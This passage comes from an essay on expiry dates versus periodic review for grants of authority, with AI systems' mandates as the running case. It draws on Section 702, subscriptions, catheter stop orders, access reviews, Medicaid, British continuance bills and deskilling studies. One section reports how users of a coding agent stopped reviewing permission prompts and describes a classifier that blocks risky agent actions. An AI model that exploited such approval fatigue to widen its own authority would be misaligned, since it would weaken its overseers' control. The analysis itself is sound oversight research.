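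A fixed wind-down like the one in Texas seems better than the obvious remedy, which is to let no subsidiary authority outlast the grant it comes from. Under that rule, the assistant could sign only very short contracts in the last months of the grant, probably at worse prices. The rule would also have caused the abrupt stop to Section 702 in June that the program's supporters had warned about for years. Texas sets the length of its wind-down in its sunset law, whereas the length of the Section 702 wind-down depended on when the court had last acted. If the court had approved the certification in July 2025 instead of March 2026, the agencies would have had only weeks left.

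The wind-down also weakened the deadline, because very little stopped in June. The House had left for recess after the vote. By November the practical deadline had become 17 March.

The November elections then gave supporters a reason to hurry. Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027, and Himes warned that "a very different 702" would emerge in the new year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said a larger bill was the only way to renew the law in 2026. But Dick Durbin, the top Democrat on the Senate judiciary committee, thought renewal before the end of the year was unrealistic.

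At the start of December, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Negotiations on the defence bill were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

### Votes in public

All three deadlines made elected politicians vote in public on powers they could otherwise have left alone. The American deadline led to four recorded votes in just over six weeks. In France, the Senate supported the 2026 extension, a committee of the Assembly deleted it, and the full Assembly restored it. The arguments on each side were public. Periodic review would have required none of these votes. Congress skipped its reviews of national emergencies for decades, but missing the April deadline for Section 702 would have let the authority lapse.

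The value of such a vote depends on what else is in the bill. The plan to put Section 702 in the defence bill would have forced members to accept or reject both together, with no separate vote on a warrant. Members who voted for the bill could later have said they were voting for soldiers' pay. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to combine the two.

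The French rule against unrelated amendments gives some protection. Because of it, supporters of algorithmic cameras lost their first extension and had to argue for it again in a more suitable bill. But RIPOST also dealt with number-plate readers and unlicensed raves, and the raves got much of the public attention. A renewal can get almost as little attention in a related bill as in an unrelated one.

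A company can avoid this more easily than a parliament can. Its board could vote on each important AI mandate separately rather than as a line in the annual budget. Directors could then pass the budget without also approving the AI system, and the minutes would show who had voted to continue the system.

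## What people do when asked to renew

Legislators who vote on a surveillance power have opponents and journalists to remind them what they are renewing, whereas the owner of the bicycle firm would have only a list of grants and a button marked "extend". How well expiry works for someone like her depends on *a*, the probability that somebody examines a grant on its expiry date, and *s*, the probability that a grant continues past that date although nobody examined it.

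Researchers don't appear to have measured the effects of expiry dates or periodic review on authority given to AI systems. They have measured similar arrangements in hospitals, subscription services and company IT departments. Some of these studies compare people whose arrangement ends if they do nothing with people whose arrangement continues by default.

### Subscriptions and replacement cards

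A streaming subscription is a standing grant, because the company may charge the customer's card every month until she cancels. When her bank replaces the card, the charge can fail, and the subscription ends unless she enters the new number. Banks replace cards that have expired or gone missing, which has little to do with whether the customer still uses the service. A replacement is therefore close to a natural experiment in which the default switches from continuing to ending.

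*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used data from a large payment card network to study ten subscription services. Customers cancelled at much higher rates in months when they had to renew actively because their card had changed. *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, follows customers whose cards changed 12 months after they signed up. The share still subscribing drops at that point, then keeps declining at its earlier pace to around 35% after 24 months. If most of those who left had lost a service they wanted, many should have signed up again and the share should have recovered. It didn't, although the summary's chart may not count everyone who came back.

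Einav and colleagues fit two models to this behaviour. In one, customers rarely think about the subscription until the failed payment makes them look at it. A deadline would then raise *a*. In the other, customers want to stop but can't face the effort of cancelling, and the new card removes that effort. A deadline would then raise *e*, the share of examined grants that people end, which was the same under expiry and review in the earlier model. On average, these obstacles to cancelling roughly double the sellers' revenue from a given group of initial subscribers. At a constant price, customers therefore pay for about twice as many months as they would if they were attentive and could cancel easily.

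This is good evidence that expiry removes things people have stopped wanting. It probably applies well to the unused permissions that pile up in computer systems. It is weaker evidence about the bicycle firm's supplier grant, because the firm uses the grant every week and would struggle without it, whereas someone whose streaming subscription lapses misses an evening's entertainment.

Sellers also avoid the deadline by using card network services that send a customer's new card number to the companies that charge her. The subscription continues, and she never has to decide whether to renew. This pushes *s* towards 1, much as refresh tokens do. A company that sells AI agents by subscription has the same reason to make renewal automatic.

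### Stop orders for urinary catheters

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains a patient's bladder. The risk of infection rises each day it stays in, and staff often leave it in after the patient stops needing it. *De-implementation strategy to Reduce the Inappropriate use of urinary and intravenous CATheters*, the plan for a Dutch study in seven hospitals, states that up to 56% of urinary and intravenous catheters are in place without an appropriate reason.

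Hospitals have tried two ways of getting catheters removed, one resembling periodic review and the other expiry. A reminder alerts a doctor or nurse that a patient still has a catheter, which stays in unless they act. A stop order makes removal the default. Either the order for the catheter expires unless the doctor renews it, or a nurse may remove the catheter without asking once none of the listed reasons for it applies.

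Loeb and colleagues (2008) tested the nurses' version in a randomised trial with 692 patients at three hospitals in Ontario. Patients with a stop order spent about 1.7 fewer days with an unneeded catheter than patients under usual care. Among the stop-order patients, 19.0% got a urinary infection and 8.6% had to have a catheter put back in, compared with 20.2% and 7.0% of the others. Both differences could be chance, so the stop order had no clear benefit or harm for patients.

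The trial compared stop orders with usual care and had no group with reminders, so it can't show which remedy works better. Meddings and colleagues (2010) pooled 14 studies and found that hospitals using either remedy had 52% fewer infections per catheter day. When they analysed the remedies separately, only stop orders shortened catheter use by a statistically significant amount, but reminders had a larger average effect, which varied widely between studies. These results don't show that stop orders are better.

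Later work hasn't settled the question. A further review by Meddings and colleagues, covering 30 studies, recommended both reminders and stop orders, according to *A Multicenter Study of Patient-Reported Infectious and Noninfectious Complications*. The guideline *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, updated in 2022, cites a 53% fall in infections with "a reminder to staff", a stop order, or both. Many of the studies behind such figures compare a hospital before and after a campaign against infections, so other changes in the campaign may account for part of the fall.

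*Current Approaches on Nurse-Performed Interventions to Prevent Healthcare-Acquired Infections* summarises a 2021 review of 99 trials on catheter removal, with 12,241 participants. Patients whose catheters came out earlier had fewer infections and less pain, but more of them needed a new catheter. Removal late at night led to fewer reinsertions than removal early in the morning.

After the order for a catheter ends, the catheter stays in unless a nurse checks the patient. The stop order in Loeb's trial therefore worked mainly by raising *a*, because it gave nurses a list to check and let them act on what they found without finding a doctor. Similarly, the owner of the bicycle firm could let the employee who handles complaints suspend the refund grant whenever mistaken refunds pass a set amount.

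That would be a sensible rule, but the hospital results are only a loose guide to how well it would work. Doctors largely agree on the reasons for a catheter, and a nurse can check them at the bedside in a minute or two. Few firms have a comparable list of reasons for letting an AI system choose suppliers.

### Managers who certify their staff's access

Rules in finance and health care require many organisations to run access reviews like the ones in Microsoft Entra. A large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers and several hundred thousand permissions.

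In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations is excessive. Their average estimate was 22.8%, but in a real case the paper cites, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Even if every revocation was correct and the organisation was typical, reviewers caught only about one excessive permission in 19. In a 2025 dissertation from the University of Regensburg, where some of the same researchers work, Groll reports that reviewers chose to keep access in 93.9% of decisions. If they removed access in all the others, they could have caught about a quarter of the excessive permissions. The two figures appear to describe the same case but don't match, so the true revocation rate is uncertain.

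The example company in the model removed 6% of its grants a year under review, close to the more favourable of these two figures. If it removed only 1.2% a year, its total would settle at about 1,667 grants instead of 333. Neither figure measures how many managers approve everything on their list, or how many of their approvals involve any thought.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment on defaults, which is probably the closest thing in this field to a test of expiry against review. The 102 participants were students in Germany, mostly of business informatics and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department, using a one-page description of who needed what. Half of the permissions were excessive. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a screen with no answer selected, one with "accept" already selected for every permission, or one with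 "reject" already selected.

| | No default | "Accept" selected | "Reject" selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions kept | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Excessive permissions removed, out of 80 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Needed permissions removed, out of 80 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the averages in the paper. Participants with "reject" preselected removed about ten more permissions than those with no default, and the employee needed roughly half of those ten. One participant, who rejected everything, accounts for a good part of those mistakes. The number of removals differed significantly between the groups, but overall accuracy did not.

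The balance would be worse in a company where 23% of permissions are excessive instead of half. If its reviewers responded to the default as the students did, for every 1,000 permissions they would remove about 13 more excessive ones and about 50 more needed ones. This is a rough calculation from a small experiment, but it's a reason to expect that people will accidentally lose many permissions they need when most permissions are needed.

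The "reject" default lowers *s*, since a permission that nobody considers ends, but the effect on the total was small. Nearly all the participants did the exercise properly, and only two of the 102 obviously accepted or rejected the whole list. Real managers may never open the list, in which case the default would decide everything. The students also had no colleagues to upset or work to interrupt by rejecting a permission. Two of the paper's four authors work for Nexis, which sells the software used in the experiment, although the mixed results don't seem promotional.

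Baumer and colleagues have a good explanation for why managers keep so much access in place. A manager who removes access that somebody needs gets a complaint the same day, and everyone knows whose decision it was. If she keeps access that nobody needs, the mistake goes unnoticed, and she shares the blame with everyone who approved it in earlier years. Both pressures would apply to AI mandates. The assistant at the bicycle firm wouldn't complain about losing the refund work, but the employee who got it back might.

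Asking reviewers for more effort doesn't reliably help. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when reviewers had to write a note for each permission, one of them typed question marks in every box. Another had seen colleagues set up email filters for the requests and never look at the filtered messages. Some organisations run reviews every quarter, although the rules require them only yearly, because they expect some reviews to fail when too few managers take part.

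Better software may not improve people's judgement either. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) designed a new screen for access reviews and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. A faster review could still raise *a*, because a manager with 150 grants to review would get further down the list before giving up.

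### Permission prompts from AI agents

People who work with coding agents answer far more requests than any manager does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and calls the result "approval fatigue". A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

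Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

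Testers also became less careful as the prompts accumulated, refusing the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly would reach 50 prompts sooner. It is still the most direct evidence of renewal fatigue here. The refusal rate fell by about the same proportion as *a* did in the earlier example where expiry did worse than review.

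Anthropic was using these results to promote a replacement for the prompts, called "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database is at stake. But this probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

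Many users had stopped answering prompts before the default changed. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some commands through. Most of those rules allowed a whole programming language, which in practice allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

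Choosing "Don't ask again" turns approval of one command into standing permission. A developer who clicks it at the fortieth prompt in an afternoon probably wants to finish her work, and may not have considered what the agent should be allowed to do next month. So asking too often can increase the authority that agents accumulate, even though each prompt is meant to limit it.

Users also let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. The longest stretches of independent work now exceed 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic argues that people still give its models less latitude than they can handle. If that's right, much of the growth in autonomy is reasonable, and careful reviewers would approve it each year too. People would then check fewer actions as automatic approval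 increased, but the mandate would be no less justified.

### Approving an action and renewing a mandate

The 97% should not be taken as an estimate of *s*, because renewing a mandate is a broader decision than answering a prompt. A developer answering a prompt needs to understand one command and decide whether the agent may run it now. Renewing a mandate means deciding whether the agent should go on doing a kind of work for the next year. To decide that well, the owner needs to know how the agent has performed, what else it is allowed to do, and who could do the work instead.

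Refusing to renew a mandate also tends to create more work than refusing a command. A developer who refuses a command usually loses a minute while the agent tries something else, but if the bicycle firm's owner refuses to renew the supplier grant, somebody has to start choosing suppliers on Monday. People will therefore probably be less willing to refuse a mandate than a command, even if they think harder about the decision.

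People seem more willing to object when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, 13 times the rejection rate for single prompts. But users who reject a plan are usually asking for a better one, and the agent still gets to do the work, so a rejection is more like renewing a grant of authority on narrower terms than letting it lapse.

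For the model, the prompts are strong evidence that *a* falls when requests are frequent, and the plans are weaker evidence that *a* can be much higher when requests are rare and substantial. Neither shows how an owner would respond to a request made once a year. The classifier in auto mode can't replace her decision. It can detect whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for, but the firm may no longer want an AI system to pay a customer a 30-dollar refund even though the refund is neither.

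### People who lost Medicaid coverage

The largest recent test of renewal by deadline took place in Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States normally check at least once a year that most members still qualify. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they didn't end anyone's coverage, so for three years coverage continued by default. From April 2023, states could end coverage again and had to check every member.

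By the autumn of 2024, more than 25 million people had lost coverage and about 56 million had kept it, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. States had found about 31% of those who lost coverage to be ineligible. The other 69% lost it for procedural reasons, for example because they hadn't returned a form or the letter had gone to an old address. So roughly one renewal in five ended coverage without a finding that the person no longer qualified.

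Some of these people probably ignored the form because they had found other insurance. But when KFF surveyed adults who had lost coverage, in early 2024, about 47% were back on Medicaid and 23% were uninsured. The survey included people who had lost coverage for any reason, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the procedural losses were mistakes. People who lose coverage for even a few months can end up without medicine.

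Automatic renewal prevented many more people from losing coverage. States can check wage records and other data and renew someone without sending her a form, and they did this for about six in ten of the people they renewed. The software still checks each person's income against a legal limit. In 2023 federal officials found that systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia were wrongly checking eligibility for whole households instead of for each member. Children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents, so some lost coverage they were entitled to. Nearly half a million people got their coverage back.

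When renewals resumed after a three-year pause, the states found almost eight million people who no longer qualified. Most of them would presumably have left the program earlier under the normal rules, which supports the idea that standing grants accumulate. But enforcing the renewal deadlines also removed more than twice as many people whom nobody had found ineligible.

In the model, the procedural losses correspond to a low *s* and a low *a*, the combination that produces the most accidental losses. A member who never saw the letter couldn't renew by habit, and the state didn't have the staff to find her. The states also had to process three years of renewals in about a year. A company could create the same problem on a smaller scale by giving all its AI grants the same expiry date.

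The bicycle firm's owner is much less likely to lose a grant she values than a Medicaid member is to lose coverage. The owner only has to click "extend" on a grant that saves her own staff work, while the member has to prove her case to an agency that can manage without her. But the owner's customers are in a position closer to that of the Medicaid members, because they don't get the renewal notice and have to wait for their refunds if she misses it.

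### Certificates that nobody renewed

When a certificate expires by accident, usually nobody wanted the service to stop. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software left tens of millions of people using the British operator O2's network without mobile data for much of a day. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for about three hours because Microsoft forgot to renew a certificate. Ericsson and Microsoft both sell technology to others and had strong reasons to keep their systems running.

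In these failures, *s* is slightly below 1 and almost none of the lapsed grants were unwanted. A company that misses one in a thousand of its 3,900 yearly renewals will have about four lapses a year, and each could stop something important. These lapses bring no benefit, because the company would have chosen to keep nearly every certificate it lost.

The outages are good reason for concern about the credentials AI agents use, which can fail in the same way. The outages are weaker evidence against expiry dates on mandates, because a firm with a dozen important mandates can put each date in a manager's calendar, and the manager might decide that one of the mandates should end.

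An expired certificate at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, caused a different kind of harm. The company had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of attack, but the device's certificate had expired many months before attackers broke in during 2017. Traffic kept flowing, so nobody noticed that the inspection had stopped. The break-in went undetected for 76 days, until the company installed a new certificate and saw the suspicious traffic. By then, the attackers had reached the personal data of more than 140 million people.

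So the effect of an expiry depends on whether it ends a power or a check on a power. If the bicycle firm's refund grant lapses, refunds stop and customers complain. But if the tool that records the assistant's refunds stops working because its token has lapsed, the refunds continue without a record, and the owner may not find out until she wants to examine them in December. She could avoid this by having the payment software block refunds whenever the recording tool isn't working.

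## Whether expiry limits the total

The owner of the bicycle firm may hand over more authority than she wants even if she reviews every grant carefully in December. She could check what the assistant has done with each one and renew only those she would make again, without ever considering how much authority they add up to. Expiry could also fail however careful her review is. An end date may make her more willing to grant authority in the first place, and her staff may have forgotten how to do the work by the time the date arrives.

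### Renewals too small to refuse

Suppose a company has given its AI systems 120 grants of authority. Each brings a benefit of 1, say a thousand dollars a year, and on its own costs 0.01 in occasional mistakes. Grants also interact, as the bicycle firm's refund and supplier grants do when someone sends false complaints, so suppose each pair adds a cost of 0.02. With *k* grants there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the total cost is 0.01*k* + 0.01*k*(*k* − 1), which simplifies to 0.01*k*².

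The 120 grants bring a benefit of 120 and cost 144, a net loss of 24, so the company would be better off with none. But a reviewer who considers one expiring grant by itself sees a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.01. She renews it, and then renews the other 119 for the same reason, each renewal being as minor as the original grant.

The best number is 50. The *k*th grant adds 0.01(2*k* − 1) to the total cost, so the 50th adds 0.99, just under its benefit, and the 51st adds 1.01. Whether a reviewer gets down to 50 depends on what she counts as the cost of a grant:

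| What she counts as a grant's cost | Cost per grant with 120 in force | Grants she keeps | What they are worth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that grant's own mistakes | 0.01 | 120 | −24 |
| An equal share of the total cost | 1.20 | 100 | 0 |
| What the company would save by ending it | 2.39 | 50 | 25 |

Many accountants would split the cost equally, which leaves the company with 100 grants that exactly cover their cost. To get the best result, the reviewer has to know which other grants are in force and redo the calculation as she goes. If 120 managers each did the calculation on the same morning, they would all find that their own grant cost 2.39, and the company would end up with no grants. So one person or committee has to review the grants together and know when to stop.

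No real company knows how much harm each pair of grants does. Many grants don't affect each other, and some combinations help. For example, an assistant that reads complaints may choose better suppliers. If harmful interactions are rare, the total harm rises roughly in line with the number of grants, and judging them separately works well enough. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how common and how harmful the interactions are, which nobody seems to have measured for AI agents.

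Accidental lapses look better in this example than they did before. With the earlier model's figures and *s* at 0.9, about eight of the 120 grants would lapse unexamined in a year. An examiner would have approved all of them, yet losing them raises the total value from −24 to about −13. Expiry can thus reduce an excessive number of grants through carelessness, but relying on this would be odd because nobody chooses which grants lapse.

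### Ways to make someone look at the sum

The owner could give related grants the same expiry date, so that she sees them side by side. If the refund grant and the supplier grant both ended on 31 December, somebody might notice that complaints feed into both. However, if she misses the date, she loses both grants at once.

A company could also cap the total number of grants. If it allows itself 50, anyone who wants a 51st has to say which existing one matters less, a comparison that isn't needed when each grant is renewed separately. But people will get around the cap by making each grant broader. "Handle customers" counts as one grant and could replace five narrow ones. When Britain began limiting new regulation in 2011, it told departments to offset the costs that new rules imposed on business, so they at least had no reason to merge ten rules into one long one. A company might similarly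 cap the money its AI systems can spend without approval, but authority over hiring or customer complaints would be harder to measure.

The most thorough method is re-granting from zero, in which every grant ends on the same day and the owner adds back the ones she wants. In the example, the first grant adds 0.99 to the company's total value, the second adds 0.97, and the 50th adds 0.01. A careful owner would stop at 50, whether she started from zero or worked down from 120. An owner who counts only each grant's own mistakes would re-grant all 120. Starting from zero therefore helps only if it changes what the owner notices. It may, because it is easier to see how a sixth grant affects five others than how one grant among 120 affects the rest.

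### Britain's bill for expiring laws

Britain long used common expiry dates. Parliament passed many laws for limited terms, then extended them in batches through an annual Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, which listed the Acts in a schedule. This gave MPs a regular chance to consider dozens of temporary powers as a whole.

MPs had little control over the bill that renewed temporary Acts each year. A committee of MPs examined the system in 1922, and a minister read out its findings in a debate recorded in Hansard (1922), the official report of British parliamentary debates. A member could propose dropping an Act from the list or adding one, but could not propose amending an Act or making it permanent. Governments always introduced the bill very late in the session, which left hardly any time for discussion, and by custom the minister in charge made no speech explaining it. The committee concluded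 that the procedure could become "a menace" to members' rights, because temporary and experimental laws continued from year to year without suitable amendment or adequate debate.

The favourite example of Jeremiah MacVeagh, the member for South Down, was the Sand Grouse Protection Act. He said people had shot all of Britain's sand grouse before Parliament passed the Act, and nobody had seen one since. Parliament had still renewed it every year, and the government now proposed to make it permanent.

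Other parliaments treated such bills similarly. Papers Past's *Expiring Laws*, a New Zealand newspaper report, describes the country's House of Representatives passing its continuance bill in five minutes, content with the premier's explanation.

Nobody seems to have asked how many temporary powers the British state should have. The committee's instructions, printed in Hansard (1922), were to consider which Acts Parliament could usefully make permanent or extend for longer. Because the laws shared an expiry date, they all came before the same people on the same evening, but those people still judged each law separately, if at all.

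The list shrank from 46 Acts in 1922 to 13 in 1933, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1934). Much of this reduction seems to be due to periodic review rather than to common expiry dates. After 1922 the government promised a committee every three years to go through the list, which a minister described in Hansard (1925) as "a sort of weeding out process". State power did not shrink nearly as much as the list, because some Acts left the list when Parliament made them permanent. If the bicycle firm's owner turned her refund grant into a standing grant, her list of expiring grants would get shorter in the same way.

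The government could keep a law even when the committee recommended letting it end. In 1925 the committee considered a 1914 emergency law on the courts. The department responsible thought it unnecessary, nobody objected, and the committee recommended letting it end, but the government put it back on the list the next year. William Wedgwood Benn complained about this in Hansard (1926), and also about two Acts that had appeared on the list for the first time. The minister replied that the government didn't have to follow every recommendation in the smallest detail, and that it had to consider parliamentary time.

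By 1970 only two items were left. In a debate in Hansard (1970), Lord Gardiner, who had recently been Lord Chancellor, said he had always hated the bill. He said departments kept asking for "just this twelve more months", sometimes for about 20 years, and he had argued with them over one Act after another. When he asked the Home Office why it kept renewing a law against horror comics that had never led to a prosecution, officials told him that the law's existence kept the comics out. He said they should then make it permanent, and after about 13 years of renewals they did. Parliament dropped a wartime power that let the Air Ministry inspect its contractors' accounts. In these cases the annual expiry date mattered much less than a senior minister's personal dislike of the procedure.

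The last important item was immigration control. Parliament had passed the original law on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War. Parliament extended the power for one year in 1919 and renewed it every year from 1920, as a minister explained in Hansard (1943). Edmund Harvey tried to remove it in 1938 (Hansard, 1938). Governments of both main parties called the arrangement unsatisfactory but kept it for half a century, until Parliament passed a permanent law in 1971.

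The renewals had some benefit once the list was down to a few items, because both houses used the annual debate to discuss how immigration control was working. When the list held 46 Acts, members had complained that they could hardly discuss any of them. A common date probably works best for a short list of related powers, if the people reviewing them can narrow a power as well as keep or drop it. Someone also has to be responsible for asking how much authority the powers add up to.

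### Aligned dates in Australia and a budget from zero

Australia has a more selective version. Regulations and similar instruments normally end after about ten years unless somebody acts to continue them. The aim is to keep laws up to date and fit for purpose, according to the Australian Parliament's *Bills Digest No. 11* (2018). Since 2012 the attorney-general has been able to give related instruments a common end date so that officials can review them together. That date can be up to five years after the first of them would have ended.

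Aligning expiry dates by subject avoids the main weakness of the British bill, which grouped unrelated subjects such as sand grouse and rent control. Officials reviewing one subject can see that two rules conflict, or that a third has become pointless, and can replace them all with a single instrument. But alignment keeps some rules in force for years beyond their original dates, and the new instrument may contain all the powers of the old ones. The attorney-general decides only the timing, so alignment makes it easier to judge how much regulation is enough but doesn't require anyone to do so.

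The best-known early test of starting from zero took place in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1962 the department told its agencies to justify every program as if it were new, instead of defending only the changes from the previous year's budget. The political scientists Aaron Wildavsky and Arthur Hammann interviewed officials afterwards for *Comprehensive versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (1965). They found that the exercise took an enormous amount of work and changed very few decisions. Laws required many of the programs, so the department couldn't end them. Officials also had no practical way to compare hundreds of programs, and many fell back on the previous year's figures. Some still welcomed the exercise, although they couldn't point to much that it had changed.

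The study covers one department in one year and depends on what officials remembered and chose to say. The bicycle firm's owner is also freer than those officials were, because no law requires her to let an assistant pay refunds. But the result is discouraging for large organisations. Starting from zero multiplies the work of reviewing, and when people run out of time, they skip the comparisons between grants, which are the purpose of the exercise.

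The owner of the bicycle firm could decide from scratch whether to renew each of her four grants in an afternoon. A company with 120 grants could do this for perhaps the ten that let AI systems spend large sums, deal with outsiders or take irreversible actions. For the rest, a crude cap seems more realistic than a full review that nobody has time to finish.

### Whether an end date makes people say yes

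A business owner who would refuse to let an AI assistant choose her suppliers indefinitely might agree to try it until Christmas. Politicians have long suspected each other of using expiry dates to win this kind of agreement. Wedgwood Benn accused governments of getting laws passed by saying they were temporary, then renewing them until they were effectively permanent. Lord Gardiner thought a backbencher might have a better chance of passing a bill by asking for one year to see how it worked.

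Underhill and Ayres put the idea to an experimental test in the autumn of 2019. They recruited 1,639 American adults online, and each read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid. The researchers randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. They also varied its end date. Some laws had none, some would expire in five years unless Congress renewed them, and some would expire in five years unless the health department certified that they had worked. Participants then rated their support from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

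| Who read which law | No end date | Ends unless renewed | Ends unless certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals reading a conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives reading a liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| All participants reading a neutral law | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |

End dates made no significant difference overall, but either kind raised liberals' support for a conservative law by more than half a point. These liberals were also more likely to believe that Congress would drop the law if it failed. End dates didn't raise conservatives' support for liberal laws in the same way, and conservatives were generally more sceptical that Congress would drop a failed law. That may explain the difference, since people who don't expect an end date to matter have little reason to see it as a concession.

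The groups in the first two rows had only about 60 to 105 people for each kind of end date, and the researchers had not designed the study to detect effects in groups that small. They also ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number. The participants were not legislators, and the result would not affect them. So this is modest evidence that an end date wins over some opponents, and fairly good evidence that it doesn't make everyone more generous. The opponents matter most, however, because in a company they are the people who stop grants. A sceptical finance director who accepts an AI system "for one year" might otherwise have blocked it for much longer.

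Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied real bills from the American Congress of 2007–2009. According to Underhill and Ayres, the study used a random sample of 1,025 bills, about 31% of which had some kind of time limit. Of the bills with a sunset provision, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. That gap overstates the effect of a sunset on passage if many of the temporary bills were routine renewals that were likely to pass anyway, and understates it if sponsors mostly add end dates to bills that are unlikely to pass.

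To get around this, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had. Their method assumes that this number affects whether a legislator includes an end date but is otherwise unrelated to whether the bill passes. They estimate that a sunset provision has an average effect of "sixty percent" on a bill's chance of passing, or about 20% for bills that already have one. If the larger figure means a proportional increase, it would raise a 5% chance of passing to 8%. The assumption about children is hard to accept, because earlier research has found that having daughters affects how congressmen vote, and it could well affect which bills they sponsor and how those bills do. It is plausible that sunset provisions help bills pass, but the estimated size of the effect deserves little confidence.

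End dates can also make authority look cheaper than it is. Official estimates put the cost of the 2017 American tax cuts at 1.5 trillion dollars over ten years, but the figure would have been about 2.2 trillion without the expiry dates on many of the cuts. Critics predicted that Congress would extend them, and in 2025 it made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent. A department head who asks for a one-year AI trial can likewise present one year of costs while privately expecting to keep the system for ten.

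In the earlier model, with *s* at 0.9, doubling new grants from 20 to 40 a year would cancel nearly all of the advantage of expiry. The total would settle at 40 / 0.13, or about 308, compared with 333 under review at 20 a year. After five years the company would have about 154 grants under expiry and 89 under review, and the total under expiry would stay higher until roughly year 40. If new grants rose by only 60%, to 32 a year, the long-run total would be about 246, still clearly better than under review.

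The experiment would suggest much less than a doubling, and some of the extra grants would be worth having. A one-year trial of an AI system can teach a company things that argument can't. The simplest precaution is to judge each new grant as though it will be renewed every year. If the owner would refuse a permanent supplier grant, she should write down what she expects to learn by December that could change her mind. If she can't think of anything, the end date is only making the grant easier to approve.

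### When nobody can take the work back

People's dependence on a power has always been a good argument for renewing it. In December 1922, days after the Irish Free State was founded, its parliament received its own continuance bill. The bill's sponsor said that most of the listed Acts had been renewed "as a matter of course" and that letting them lapse would cause some dislocation (Dáil Éireann, 1922). He may well have been right. But the longer people arrange their affairs around a power, the more dislocation its end will cause, whether or not the power was a good idea.

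A further problem with AI systems is that the people who used to do the work may lose the ability to do it. Suppose the bicycle firm's owner calculates that she would be 3,000 dollars a year better off if an employee chose the suppliers. If she does this in the first December, the employee who used to choose them needs 1,000 dollars' worth of time to relearn the prices, so she lets the grant lapse. If she does it in the third December, that employee has left, and finding and training someone would cost 9,000 dollars. The change would then take three years to pay for itself, so she renews the grant, although the assistant has not improved. In the model, *e* has fallen to zero for this grant even though she examined it carefully.

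The most discussed recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

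A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but lost skill may not have caused it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, who works on clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate without it. That would be surprising if only the doctors' unaided skill had changed.

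People who start work after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. One session with one library is weak evidence about a whole career. But if a firm gives all its supplier decisions to an assistant, no junior buyers will learn by making small mistakes, and in ten years the firm will have no senior buyers.

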